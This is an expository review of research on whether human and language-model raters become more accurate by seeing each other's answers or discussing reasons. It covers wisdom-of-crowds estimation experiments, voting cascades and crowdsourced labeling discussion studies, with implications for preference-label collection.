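Developers now often use language models as raters, and models can also herd. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. The process followed the stages of a real conference, from separate reviews to the authors' replies, a discussion and a final decision. They then compared the models' reviews and decisions with those of the original human reviewers.

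Working separately, each model agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even combined, the models' reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers pointed out.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but not closer to the human ratings. A developer would see the same pattern if raters were merely herding. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and telling them not to conform. None of the six restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

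The errors carried over into final decisions. Nine models acted as the senior reviewer who decides whether to accept a paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it when given the human reviews instead.

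Part of that gap is unsurprising. The conference based its decisions on the human reviews, so a model that reads those reviews is more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not it was right. The models also get no credit in the count of missed weaknesses for real problems that only they noticed. The study measures agreement with people, who also make mistakes when reviewing papers.

Human raters may gain more from reading each other's judgments than these models did, because the models shared far more of their errors than the human reviewers did. If two reviewers have overlooked the same flaw, neither can point it out to the other. Ruth can help Owen because she knows about the drug interaction and he doesn't.

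## When has seeing other people's answers made groups more accurate?

In a number of experiments, groups became more accurate after seeing each other's answers. Most of these experiments asked people to estimate a quantity, such as the calories in a meal. Participants answered privately and then revised their answers, whereas Eickhoff's workers saw a vote count before forming a view. Several of the experiments were replies to a 2011 paper that reported no real improvement.

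### Closer answers without a better average

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students were in groups of twelve but sat in separate cubicles, and they answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's estimates on two others, and nothing on the remaining two. They earned money for being close to the truth but not for agreeing with each other.

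A few students guessed far too high, which raised the ordinary average of the first guesses to 838 murders, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 174.

When students could see each other's estimates, their answers moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the error of the geometric mean fell only slightly. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, which made the group's estimates less useful to an outsider.

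A smaller spread doesn't by itself make an average worse. For any set of estimates,

Squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates

Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, with a squared error of 100. Their individual squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the variance of their guesses is 900. If both people then move to 110, the variance falls to 0 and the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the group's average is still 110, with the same squared error as before.

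The Zurich students must therefore have become more accurate individually, at least on the logarithmic scale. The exchange would have helped anyone relying on one student's final answer, but it would have done very little for people averaging all twelve, and the close agreement might have misled them.

This result surprised Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, who point out in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) that earlier research had found feedback helpful when it consisted of statistics or arguments. In their own experiment, people could chat as well as see each other's numbers. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith later reanalyzed both datasets in *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) and found that the group's mean became more accurate in 55% of the trials with chat and 72% of the trials from Zurich. The Zurich figure doesn't necessarily contradict Lorenz and colleagues,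 because a count of improved trials doesn't reflect how large each change was, and an ordinary mean can improve when a geometric mean doesn't.

### Equal neighbors or one person at the center

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied whose estimates each participant could see. Online participants in groups of 40 estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They made a first estimate privately, then had two chances to revise it, each time seeing the average estimate of the people they were connected to.

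In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbors. In another 13, one randomly chosen person was at the center and saw the average of the other 39 people's estimates. Those 39 saw only the central person's estimate. People in eight control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The table gives the error of each group's average in standard deviations of the first estimates, so if the first estimates had a standard deviation of 100 calories, an error of 0.70 would be 70 calories.

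| Group | Error before | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbors each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Central person, who pulled the group toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Central person, who pulled the group away from it | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No information about others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

When each person had four neighbors, the average answer became more accurate in 12 of the 13 groups. The gain was modest, about 11%. Individuals improved more, with their typical error falling from 0.99 to 0.76.

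Hiring more people could not have produced the same gain. If the 40 people's errors had been random, their average would typically have been off by about 0.15 standard deviations (0.96/√40). The actual error was 0.70, so nearly all of it came from a bias that most of the group shared. Averaging more estimates would not have removed that bias, but exchanging estimates removed a little of it.

The groups with a central person did very well or rather badly, depending on who that person was. The central person pulled the group toward the truth on 30 estimates and away from it on 27, so the arrangement didn't reliably help or hurt. Choosing someone who had done well before wouldn't have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another. Past accuracy would probably be more informative if a pharmacist were judging medical answers, because a pharmacist's knowledge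 helps on many items.

### How the average moves

These results fit a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person moves part of the way toward their neighbors:

New estimate = a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average of neighbors' estimates

The weight a is between 0 and 1, and is higher for more stubborn people. More than 80% of the revisions in the experiment fell within the model's range. Among these, people gave their own estimate an average weight of 0.63 the first time and 0.74 the second.

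In the example below, four people estimate the calories in a meal that contains 700. Each then sees the average of the other three estimates, and the more accurate people give their own estimate more weight.

| First estimate | Average of the other three | Weight on own estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 420 | 0.90 | 636 |
| 540 | 460 | 0.75 | 520 |
| 420 | 500 | 0.50 | 460 |
| 300 | 540 | 0.25 | 480 |

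The group's average rises from 480 to 524, 44 calories closer to the truth. The only new information anyone received was the others' guesses. The gain comes entirely from the inaccurate people moving further than the accurate ones. If all four had used a weight of 0.5, their estimates would have become 540, 500, 460 and 420, and the average would have stayed at 480. If the weights had been reversed, with the most accurate person moving furthest, the average would have fallen to 436.

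Now the person who guessed 300 is at the center and completely sure of their answer. The other three see only the 300, and each moves halfway toward it. Their estimates become 480, 420 and 360, and the group's average falls from 480 to 390. After another round it is 345. If the person who guessed 660 had been at the center and equally sure, the average would have risen to 570 after one round.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that people who were further from the truth revised their answers more, even after allowing for how far each person was from their neighbors' answers. The correlation was 0.25, so plenty of stubborn people were wrong. The link makes sense if people who know something relevant are less willing to change their answers. Ruth has a reason to keep her answer on the headache item because she knows about the drug interaction, while Owen has only an impression. But some people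 are stubborn by temperament, and they would pull the group toward their first answers whether or not those were right.

### Partisans, clinicians and a choice of whom to follow

*The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (Becker, Porter and Centola, 2019) found that groups made up entirely of Democrats or entirely of Republicans became more accurate rather than more biased when members could revise their answers after seeing the average answer of others in their party. According to Inverse, 2,240 people took part in two online experiments. They answered factual questions that tend to divide the parties, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. In a statement from the GW School of Media and Public Affairs, Becker said that earlier research had shown this kind of exchange working in mixed groups, but that theories of polarization had predicted the opposite for like-minded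 groups.

This result is encouraging for preference raters, who share instructions and often tastes. But the partisans were estimating facts, so someone who knew the true unemployment rate could keep their answer even when the others disagreed. If raters share a taste for long answers, there is no comparable fact to correct it.

Seeing peers' answers has also helped clinicians. In *Experimental evidence for structured information-sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023), Centola and colleagues compared clinicians who could see their peers' estimates with clinicians who reconsidered a case alone. Those who could see the estimates made fewer diagnostic errors and recommended better treatments. The weakest clinicians improved most, and the best did not get worse.

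In all of these experiments, the organizers decided who saw whose answers. In *The Wisdom of the Network* (2018), Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues instead studied networks in which people received feedback on performance and could change their connections. The group's collective estimate was more accurate than that of its best member, and the network adapted when the quality of people's information changed. In effect, a central position no longer depends on luck, because people can disconnect from someone who keeps getting things wrong.

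A labeling project could imitate this only if it knew some of the right answers. If the only feedback were how often each rater agreed with the others, raters would learn to follow whoever best predicted the majority.

### Small groups that work separately

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of discussion on an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

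The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the first estimates of all 1,400 people in those groups. The average error on questions that people hadn't discussed fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement.

Working in separate groups seems to have been important. Discussion brought answers closer together within each group but pushed the groups further apart. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of answers from people who had talked to each other. Twenty people who all talked together would have produced one opinion, with no other groups' answers to offset its errors.

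But the gain depended on having several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Preference projects typically pay for three to five raters per pair, so on this evidence they would gain nothing by replacing independent labels with one minute of discussion.

Longer discussions have produced more accurate answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, gave 125 groups of four people up to five minutes to discuss each question in an online chatroom. On a standardized scale, a single group's answer had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of its members' first estimates.

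Accuracy also varied with what the groups talked about. Some mostly compared their initial guesses and settled on a number in between. Others broke the question into parts. One way to estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for instance, is to compare it to a 100-story building with stories of about 3.5 meters, which gives 350 meters. Groups that did more of this kind of reasoning tended to have lower errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

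To test whether breaking the problem down itself improved accuracy, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 new groups to do so and another 30 to share and combine their numbers. The groups that broke the problem down were more accurate by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a further experiment with 160 people, this method helped those who used it in a group more than those who used it alone.

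Raters could break a comparison down in the same way, by asking whether each headache answer is safe, whether it says when to get urgent help, and how much the person will read. But checking facts one by one differs from multiplying rough guesses, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to questions where people choose between categories.

A five-minute discussion among four people also takes 20 minutes of paid time, enough to collect several more independent labels. Discussion is therefore best saved for items that most raters get wrong on their own.

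### When a dominant voice helps

Equal influence isn't always best for numerical estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, combined four earlier experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. They modeled a group's final answer as

Group answer = ω × influential person's estimate + (1 − ω) × average of all estimates

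Here ω runs from 0, when everyone has equal influence, to 1, when one person decides. In the data, more equal influence worked better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around their center, while more concentrated influence did when a few estimates were extremely high.

An extreme example shows why. Nine people correctly guess that a jar holds 100 candies, and a tenth guesses 2,000, so the average is 290. If ω is 0.5 and the influential person is one of the nine, the group's answer becomes 195. An influential person chosen at random will be one of the nine 90% of the time, but otherwise the answer rises to 1,145.

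This may explain some of the conflicting results, since whether interaction helps depends partly on the kind of question. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already used a mathematical model to argue that the group's initial accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps. But this is a weak reason to give one preference rater more influence. The median of the ten guesses is 100 without any interaction, and a rater using a scale from −3 to 3 can't give an answer as extreme as 2,000.

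*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) nevertheless calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Both views can be right if centralization has a large effect on accuracy, but whether it helps or hurts depends on people's initial estimates.

### Conditions for a gain

The experiments suggest several conditions under which a group's average is likely to improve:

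- People commit to a private answer first. Otherwise there may be little independent information to exchange, and early mistakes can spread as they do in a cascade.
- Nobody has much more influence than the others, unless that person is known to be more accurate or a few wild estimates would otherwise dominate the average.
- People who are right change their answers less than people who are wrong.
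- People get feedback on accuracy if they can choose whom to follow. Becker, Brackbill and Centola's groups improved without it, but they had no choice about their neighbors.

A preference project can have raters label privately first and can hide their seniority. It can't make accurate raters resist changing their answers, but it could check whether they do by including items with known answers and comparing first and revised labels. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) propose using people's resistance to improve the group's estimate. Navajas and colleagues tried a version of this on their data, giving more weight to people who had changed their answers least, but the answers that groups reached by talking were more accurate.

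On matters of taste, a rater who won't change their answer may just feel strongly, so the developer would learn little from the refusal about who is right.

### What happens when people vote

The gains above concern averages, but most preference labels are choices. A rater who must choose A or B can keep their answer or switch it, but can't settle on something in between.

Exchanging estimates can make a group's average more accurate but its yes-or-no votes less accurate. In the earlier example, the exchange moved the four people's average 44 calories closer to the truth. But if they voted on whether the meal contains more than 650 calories, one person would correctly vote yes before the exchange, based on an estimate of 660. Nobody would vote yes afterward, because that person's estimate falls to 636.

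Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found a real case of this in the 2017 data. A meal contained 729 calories, and 74% of a group wrongly put it below 600. After people saw each other's estimates, the group's average improved from 435 to 466, but the share who put the meal below 600 rose to 84%.

They also found that if people converge on a shared number, the original majority grows unless the cutoff lies between the group's initial median and that number. This holds whether or not the majority is right. Only 21% of individual estimates across the three datasets fell in that gap, so if the cutoff were picked at random from people's own estimates, the majority would grow about 79% of the time.

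They then ran a new experiment in which people saw only each other's votes. In each of 60 trials, 20 people answered one question with two options, such as whether more or less than 60% of Americans think science and technology improve our lives. Participants earned more for right answers and could change their vote after seeing how the others had voted.

| Group's first vote | Groups | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | Unchanged | Average change in correct votes |
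|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | +9.3 points |
| Majority wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | −6.3 points |

The one remaining group started with an even split and became less accurate.

People who were wrong changed their vote more often than people who were right (21% compared with 13%). A similar tendency was enough to improve the average in the numerical experiments, but here it wasn't enough to correct a group whose majority was wrong. People who see that they are in the majority see little reason to reconsider. If 8 of 20 people are right, and 2 of them switch to the wrong answer while only 1 of the other 12 switches to the right one, the number who are right falls to 7.

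Across the 59 groups that began with a majority, gains slightly outweighed losses, raising the average share of correct votes by about 2.4 percentage points. That would be a small improvement for a developer who scored raters individually, but one who kept only the majority's choice would see almost no difference, because none of the 33 correct majorities shrank and at most four of the 26 wrong ones could have been overturned.

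The vote margins changed the most, and a reward model learns from these if the developer keeps the individual votes. In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74% after people saw the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap in favor of the wrong answer would grow from 0.12, which is close to a toss-up, to 1.05, which is a clear preference.

Conversation may not prevent this. Simoiu and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that group deliberation made answers more accurate when individuals were right more often than chance, and less accurate when they were right less often than chance. A minority with a good argument can still win, and raters comparing two answers can point to specific errors, as the experiments on discussion in labeling tasks show. But Becker, Guilbeault and Smith expect such reversals to be exceptions,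 partly because analyses of jury deliberations suggest that the initial majority usually prevails.

Confidence ratings aren't a dependable remedy either. They would help if confident people were usually right, but on questions with two options, the confident people are often the ones who are wrong. For example, many people may feel sure ibuprofen is safe because it is so familiar.

A scale that records how strongly raters prefer an answer, like the one for HelpSteer2-Preference, is closer to the numerical tasks, because raters can move from "better" to "slightly better" without changing which answer they prefer. If they saw each other's ratings and revised their own, the average might become more accurate, as it did for calories. The developer would have to use that average instead of counting how many raters favored each answer. None of these experiments tested this on preference labels,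 and an average rating can be accurate only where one answer really is better.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith advise collecting votes independently when a decision has to be made by vote. They suggest that if people must talk, they discuss facts without revealing opinions. For example, Ruth could mention the drug interaction and Owen the emergency advice before either says which answer they prefer.

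## Does discussing the reasons improve labels?

Workers usually label questions with right answers more accurately after discussing their reasons with someone else. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Eickhoff's workers had done worse when they saw vote counts. Each worker first answered a task alone. Two workers with the same task then entered a chat room, saw each other's answers and had two minutes to explain their reasoning. Afterwards, each submitted a final answer, which didn't have to match their partner's.

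In one of Ho and Yin's experiments, 388 workers used a table of breed features to decide whether the dog in a photo was a Siberian husky or a malamute. In another, 382 workers read license plates from photos, and in a third, 250 transcribed recordings of about five seconds. Each worker got six tasks, two with discussion and four without, and didn't know in advance which kind would come first. Ho and Yin randomized the order and compared the first two tasks, so the results don't depend on which workers like talking.

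Workers made fewer errors with discussion in all three experiments. On about 20% of the dog photos, most workers labeling alone chose the wrong breed, so hiring more of them would not have corrected those labels. After discussion, the majority was wrong on only about 10%. In the experiment by Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, where people saw votes without reasons, at most four of the 26 wrong majorities were overturned. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that discussing reasons can correct a mistaken majority that seeing votes alone would reinforce.

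One discussed label could take as long as nine solo ones. Solo workers needed about 16 seconds per photo, while workers in pairs spent about 21 seconds on their own answer and then up to two minutes talking.

### More effort, a second look or new information

People who know they will have to defend an answer may try harder. To measure this, Ho and Yin compared solo workers' answers with the answers paired workers gave before they started talking. The paired workers had learned nothing from each other yet, so any advantage had to come from knowing they had a partner. Paired workers spent longer on the dog photos, but their initial answers were significantly more accurate only in the transcription task. Their accuracy improved in all three tasks between the first answer and the final one, so most of the benefit came after the conversation began.

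Judging by the chat logs, discussion seems to have helped workers make out unclear details. In one pair, a worker thought a speaker with a strong accent had said "winning". The other supported this by pointing out that the speaker also pronounced "was" with a v, which would explain why the word sounded like "vinning". Another pair worked out a license plate that neither had been sure of.

But workers who talked also got a second look at the task, and might have corrected some mistakes without a partner. *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018) tested this with workers who judged whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. One group reconsidered their answers alone. A second group reconsidered after seeing who had agreed and disagreed with them, but without discussion. A third group discussed the disagreement in writing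 before reconsidering.

Only the workers who discussed the disagreement did significantly better than workers had done on their first attempt, and they also did significantly better than the other two groups. This supports Ho and Yin's explanation, but the comparison groups had only 24 and 26 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from a second look. Schaekermann and colleagues also excluded revised answers of "irresolvable" when they calculated accuracy. This may have raised the discussion group's score if people chose that option on sentences they would have got wrong.

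In Ho and Yin's experiments, the improvement didn't carry over to later solo work. Workers who had just discussed two tasks did no better on the next two solo tasks than workers who hadn't discussed any. Ho and Yin then tried a task in which workers saw two meals and chose the one with more of some nutrient, such as protein. Discussion again improved the answers workers discussed, but they did better on later solo tasks only when the new meals tested the same idea as the earlier ones and an expert had explained the earlier answers.

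A further experiment with 494 workers gave the same expert explanations to people who had worked alone. They then made errors on 22.7% of the later tasks, compared with 27.3% for those who had also discussed the tasks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that discussion added anything to the expert's explanation. Workers often learned something too specific, such as that peanut butter has more protein than banana, which doesn't show whether it has more than cream cheese. A developer who wants to train raters would therefore do better to give them expert feedback than to have them talk to each other, at least over a handful of short tasks.

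### Why a reason can do more than a vote

A label without a reason is only as reliable as the rater who gave it. If Owen and Ruth are each right 70% of the time and prefer different answers to a question about headaches, their labels cancel out, and Owen can't tell whether Ruth knows something he doesn't or has made a mistake.

If Ruth writes that ibuprofen can interact with blood-pressure tablets, Owen can look it up. Suppose he finds the interaction confirmed in a source that is right 95% of the time, and that the interaction is enough to make B the better answer. The confirmation favors B by 19 to 1, while Owen's first impression favored A by 2.33 to 1. The combined odds are about 8 to 1 for B, a probability of 89%. Ruth's general reliability no longer matters much, because Owen has checked the claim himself.

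Checking a fact is also easier than thinking of it. Owen could have looked up the interaction before he chose, but he didn't know there was anything to look up. A rater who points to a wrong date in an answer, or to a line of code that fails, helps a colleague in the same way. The claim that an answer "sounds more caring" is harder to check, so a colleague who accepts it is mostly relying on the rater's taste.

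Pairing people who disagree makes it more likely that one of them has useful information to pass on. When a question has two possible answers and two workers choose different ones, one of them must be right, whereas two workers who make the same mistake may only reassure each other.

### Reading one argument or having a conversation

Workers don't have to be online at the same time to exchange reasons. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) split the process into three small tasks. A worker first answers a question, then may have to justify the answer in writing, and finally reconsiders it after reading an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer. They tested this on difficult sentences about where people had lived, using tricky rules. For example, a worker could assume that a national official had lived in the country they served, but not that someone had lived in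 a city just because they worked there.

Workers who only assessed the sentences were right 59% of the time, while those who did all three tasks were right 71% of the time. More than half of this gain appeared before anyone read an opposing argument, since workers who knew they had to justify their answers were right 66% of the time on their first attempt. However, Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra writing had driven away less careful workers. If writing a reason does make people more accurate, a project can get that benefit without showing raters each other's judgments. HelpSteer2-Preference may already benefit, because its raters write a reason for every choice.

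In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the single written argument with a live conversation. Their system matched workers who disagreed and let them argue for as long as they found it useful. If they still disagreed, either of them could later discuss the same question with someone else. The instructions gave each rule a short name so workers could cite it quickly. Workers also practiced recognizing good arguments before they began.

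On 23 difficult sentences, most of them from the MicroTalk experiments, live argument raised accuracy much more than a single written counterargument did, but it also cost much more. The last row of the table shows a worker's pay for these exchanges per additional correct answer that worker ended up with.

| | One written counterargument | Live argument |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
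| Worker time per exchange | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Pay per worker per exchange | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Exchanges per worker | 16.8 | 7.7 |
| Questions per worker | 23 | 7 or 8 |
| Pay per additional right answer | about 54 cents | about $3 |

Workers spent part of those 225 seconds waiting for their partner to reply. Chen and colleagues think that a version in which people reply when they have time would cost much less, but they didn't build one.

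Discussion helped more on a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers. Workers had to find the word that was related to at least one of the positive clues but to none of the negative ones. In a practice example, the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed", and the options were "business", "card" and "knot". A worker who chose "knot" because people tie knots would be wrong, since a knot is also a unit of speed. Once a partner points this out, there is little room for disagreement. The 12 workers were right 66.7% of the time on their own and 98.8% after discussion, when only one of 84 answers was wrong.

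Written arguments would not have worked well here, because each worker would have had to argue against up to nine alternatives in advance. In a conversation, each worker only had to explain what was wrong with their partner's choice. Preference raters usually choose between just two answers, but each answer may contain a dozen claims, and a rater who writes a reason in advance can't know which claims a colleague has misread.

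### When people accept a bad argument

Discussion can also talk people out of right answers. Suppose a share p of workers start out right, a share a of those who are wrong switch to the right answer, and a share b of those who are right switch away from it. Then

Accuracy afterwards = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Discussion raises accuracy only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of workers who are right at the start, a is the chance that a wrong worker switches, and b is the chance that a right worker switches. If 59% of workers are right at the start, as in MicroTalk, wrong workers must be more than 1.4 times as likely to switch as right workers. If 90% are right, they must be more than nine times as likely. Discussing easy items can therefore lower accuracy even when wrong workers are more likely to switch than right ones. When two workers disagree on a two-option question,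 exactly one is right, so discussion helps if right workers persuade their partners more often than wrong workers do.

Discussing the reasons doesn't always improve labels. In an early prototype of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues were surprised to find that bad arguments led almost as many workers away from the right answer as good arguments led toward it. They also found that showing workers an argument for each side before they answered didn't make them more likely to choose correctly.

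Better-written arguments changed workers' answers more often, but about the same share of the changes were in the right direction. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's counterargument and 46% of the time after reading one the researchers had written. Final accuracy was higher with the researchers' arguments (80% compared with 71%), but the difference was only marginally significant.

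Those workers became more accurate overall because arguments moved more of them toward the right answer than away from it. Discussion could make labels worse in a group where the most persuasive people are often wrong. A rater who writes fluently but has overlooked the drug interaction may persuade more colleagues than one who knows about it but explains it badly.

Drapeau and colleagues dealt with bad arguments by selecting workers whose justifications had long words and sentences, as measured by a standard readability formula. Those workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering, compared with 71% for all workers. Their first answers were no better than average, so they seem to have been better at recognizing a good argument. In trials by Chen and colleagues, however, the same rule had little effect and excluded many workers, so they trained people to judge arguments instead. The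 rule could also exclude good raters who write plainly or are working in a second language.

Average accuracy after discussion doesn't show how many people were talked out of a right answer, because others may have switched to the right one. On the word puzzles, this can have affected at most one final answer, because only one was wrong. Bad arguments had more chance to mislead workers on the sentences about where people lived. Workers often cited the official rules by name in those discussions, but the discussions with citations were no more likely to end in the right answer. Citing a rule may make a claim sound more authoritative even when the rule doesn't apply.

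Workers can also carry an argument from one discussion into another with a different partner. In 16% of the discussions of these sentences that ended in the right answer, a worker explicitly reused a point from an earlier conversation. This is useful if the point is correct, but it also means that labels from different pairs aren't fully independent, and that one persuasive mistake could affect many of them.

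The effect of a dominant participant is less clear. Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree, and more likely to agree on the right answer, when one member wrote much more than another, perhaps because that member was explaining a rule and the others had little to add. This is compatible with the GlobalLogic worker's account of raters being bullied into changing their answers. Workers in the study used pseudonyms, revised their answers individually, couldn't see each other's revised answers until everyone had finished, and could declare a case irresolvable, so someone who had been outtalked could keep their answer. That is much harder in a meeting that has to end in agreement.

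Payment may also have made participants more likely to accept the better arguments. Ho and Yin paid ten cents for each correct final answer, and Chen and colleagues paid an extra 25 cents for having the right answer at the end of a puzzle discussion. A developer can offer such a bonus only on items whose answers it already knows. On other items, raters may care more about finishing quickly or pleasing a reviewer.

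### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Some disagreements come from a missed detail, and others from an unclear question or a difference in judgment. To study these kinds of disagreement, Schaekermann and colleagues had 316 workers label both the sentences about people and places and Amazon reviews that might be sarcastic. They put workers into groups of three with one dissenter. About a third of the groups they analyzed had lost a member and continued as a pair. After two rounds of discussion, each worker gave a revised answer and said what they thought had caused the disagreement.

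The groups were less likely to agree when members called a case subjective. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement were about a ninth as high if everyone in the group gave this reason as if nobody did. They were about a quarter as high if everyone cited a vague definition, or if everyone cited evidence that pointed both ways. But workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree about it.

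In cases that had a known answer and ended in agreement, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to agree on the right answer. The task's instructions told workers to judge only by what the sentence said, so a colleague could point out that someone had assumed too much. Groups that said the case needed more expertise were more likely to agree on the wrong answer. If neither Owen nor Ruth had known about the drug interaction, talking might only have made them more confident that ibuprofen was fine.

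Groups of three with one dissenter agreed on the majority's original answer about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged people from simply following the majority. The evidence is fairly weak, because the other half includes groups that never agreed as well as groups in which the dissenter persuaded the other two. It does show that being outnumbered two to one didn't usually make the dissenter give in.

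In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, a 2018 study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease separately, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. When the consensus differed from their original majority vote, the most common reason was that the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In a discussion, one specialist can point to the spot and the others can look again. But the study used the consensus as the standard for judging the earlier grades, so the comparison can't show how often the specialists agreed on a mistake.

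When raters disagree because the question is unclear, they don't need to persuade each other. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) starts from the problem that labeling instructions are often incomplete, which leads careful workers to interpret the same category differently. Screening out bad workers doesn't solve this and may punish honest workers. In its procedure, workers vote on an item, explain their votes if they disagree, and then use the explanations to sort the disputed items into categories. The person who commissioned the labels can then see what the instructions didn't cover and decide how to treat each category.

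For preference labels, one such category might be "the short answer is easier to read but leaves out a warning". The developer could decide once whether the warning matters more than readability, instead of having hundreds of pairs of raters argue about it. This works only if the developer has the authority to decide. It would be a poor way to find out what the public prefers, because the developer's answer would replace the public's.

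### When a discussion is worth its price

A fixed budget can buy a few discussed labels or many independent ones. Drapeau and colleagues simulated this choice for MicroTalk, in which each small task cost five cents. Without worker selection, MicroTalk did about as well as plain voting at 30 cents per question, enough to buy six independent labels. With selected workers and 40 cents per question, it reached 77% accuracy, compared with 64% for independent labels weighted by each worker's estimated reliability. As the budget rose to $1.20, MicroTalk reached 84%, while independent labels never got above 65%.

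Drapeau and colleagues chose sentences that most workers found confusing, so independent votes stopped improving after three or four workers. On ordinary questions, independent votes would be much more accurate, and MicroTalk would have fewer errors to correct. Preference projects also tend to collect only three to five labels per pair, fewer than MicroTalk needed to be worthwhile without selection.

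Discussion also makes a pair's labels more correlated, so they have to be more accurate to be worth as much as two independent labels. In a follow-up to the experiments with pairs, *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) confirmed on three types of tasks that discussion improves work. They also developed a method that decides, as the work proceeds, whether and when to pay for a discussion, based on its higher cost and the correlation it adds. In their tests, the method gave the buyer more overall value than the simpler strategies they compared it with.

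Chen and colleagues say that people who need training data may do better to skip discussion and buy more labels, even if they're imperfect. They would reserve live argument for the hardest tasks, such as building difficult test sets or making high-stakes decisions. This makes sense when labeling mistakes are random, but a larger dataset doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, such as overlooking the drug interaction.

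None of these experiments involved comparing a language model's answers or training a model on labels given after a discussion. The two-meal task is the closest to preference labeling because workers chose between two options, but it had a correct answer, since one meal contained more protein. A developer could test the effect on training by taking a sample of answer pairs with known factual errors and training one reward model on raters' private first labels and another on the labels they gave after talking.

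## Do these results hold when there is no right answer?

Discussion between raters helps most with the parts of a preference label that one rater can prove to another, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood pressure tablet. The experiments in which discussion made labels more accurate measured accuracy against an answer key. There is no answer key for how long a response should be, so if raters discuss length and agree, nobody can check whether the label improved.

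### Answers that one person can prove to another

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from judgmental tasks, which call for an opinion about what is good or appropriate. In *Basic Concepts in Group Problem Solving*, Laughlin (2011) writes that cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals, but he concentrates on intellective problems.

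Whether someone can demonstrate an answer depends on the group as well as the question. Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that four conditions must hold: the members share a way of reasoning about the problem, they have enough information, those who are wrong can recognize the right answer, and someone who is right has the ability, motivation and time to explain it. The drug interaction meets these conditions if Owen trusts the same medical sources as Ruth and has a minute to look it up. If he doesn't have time, neither of them can prove the other wrong.

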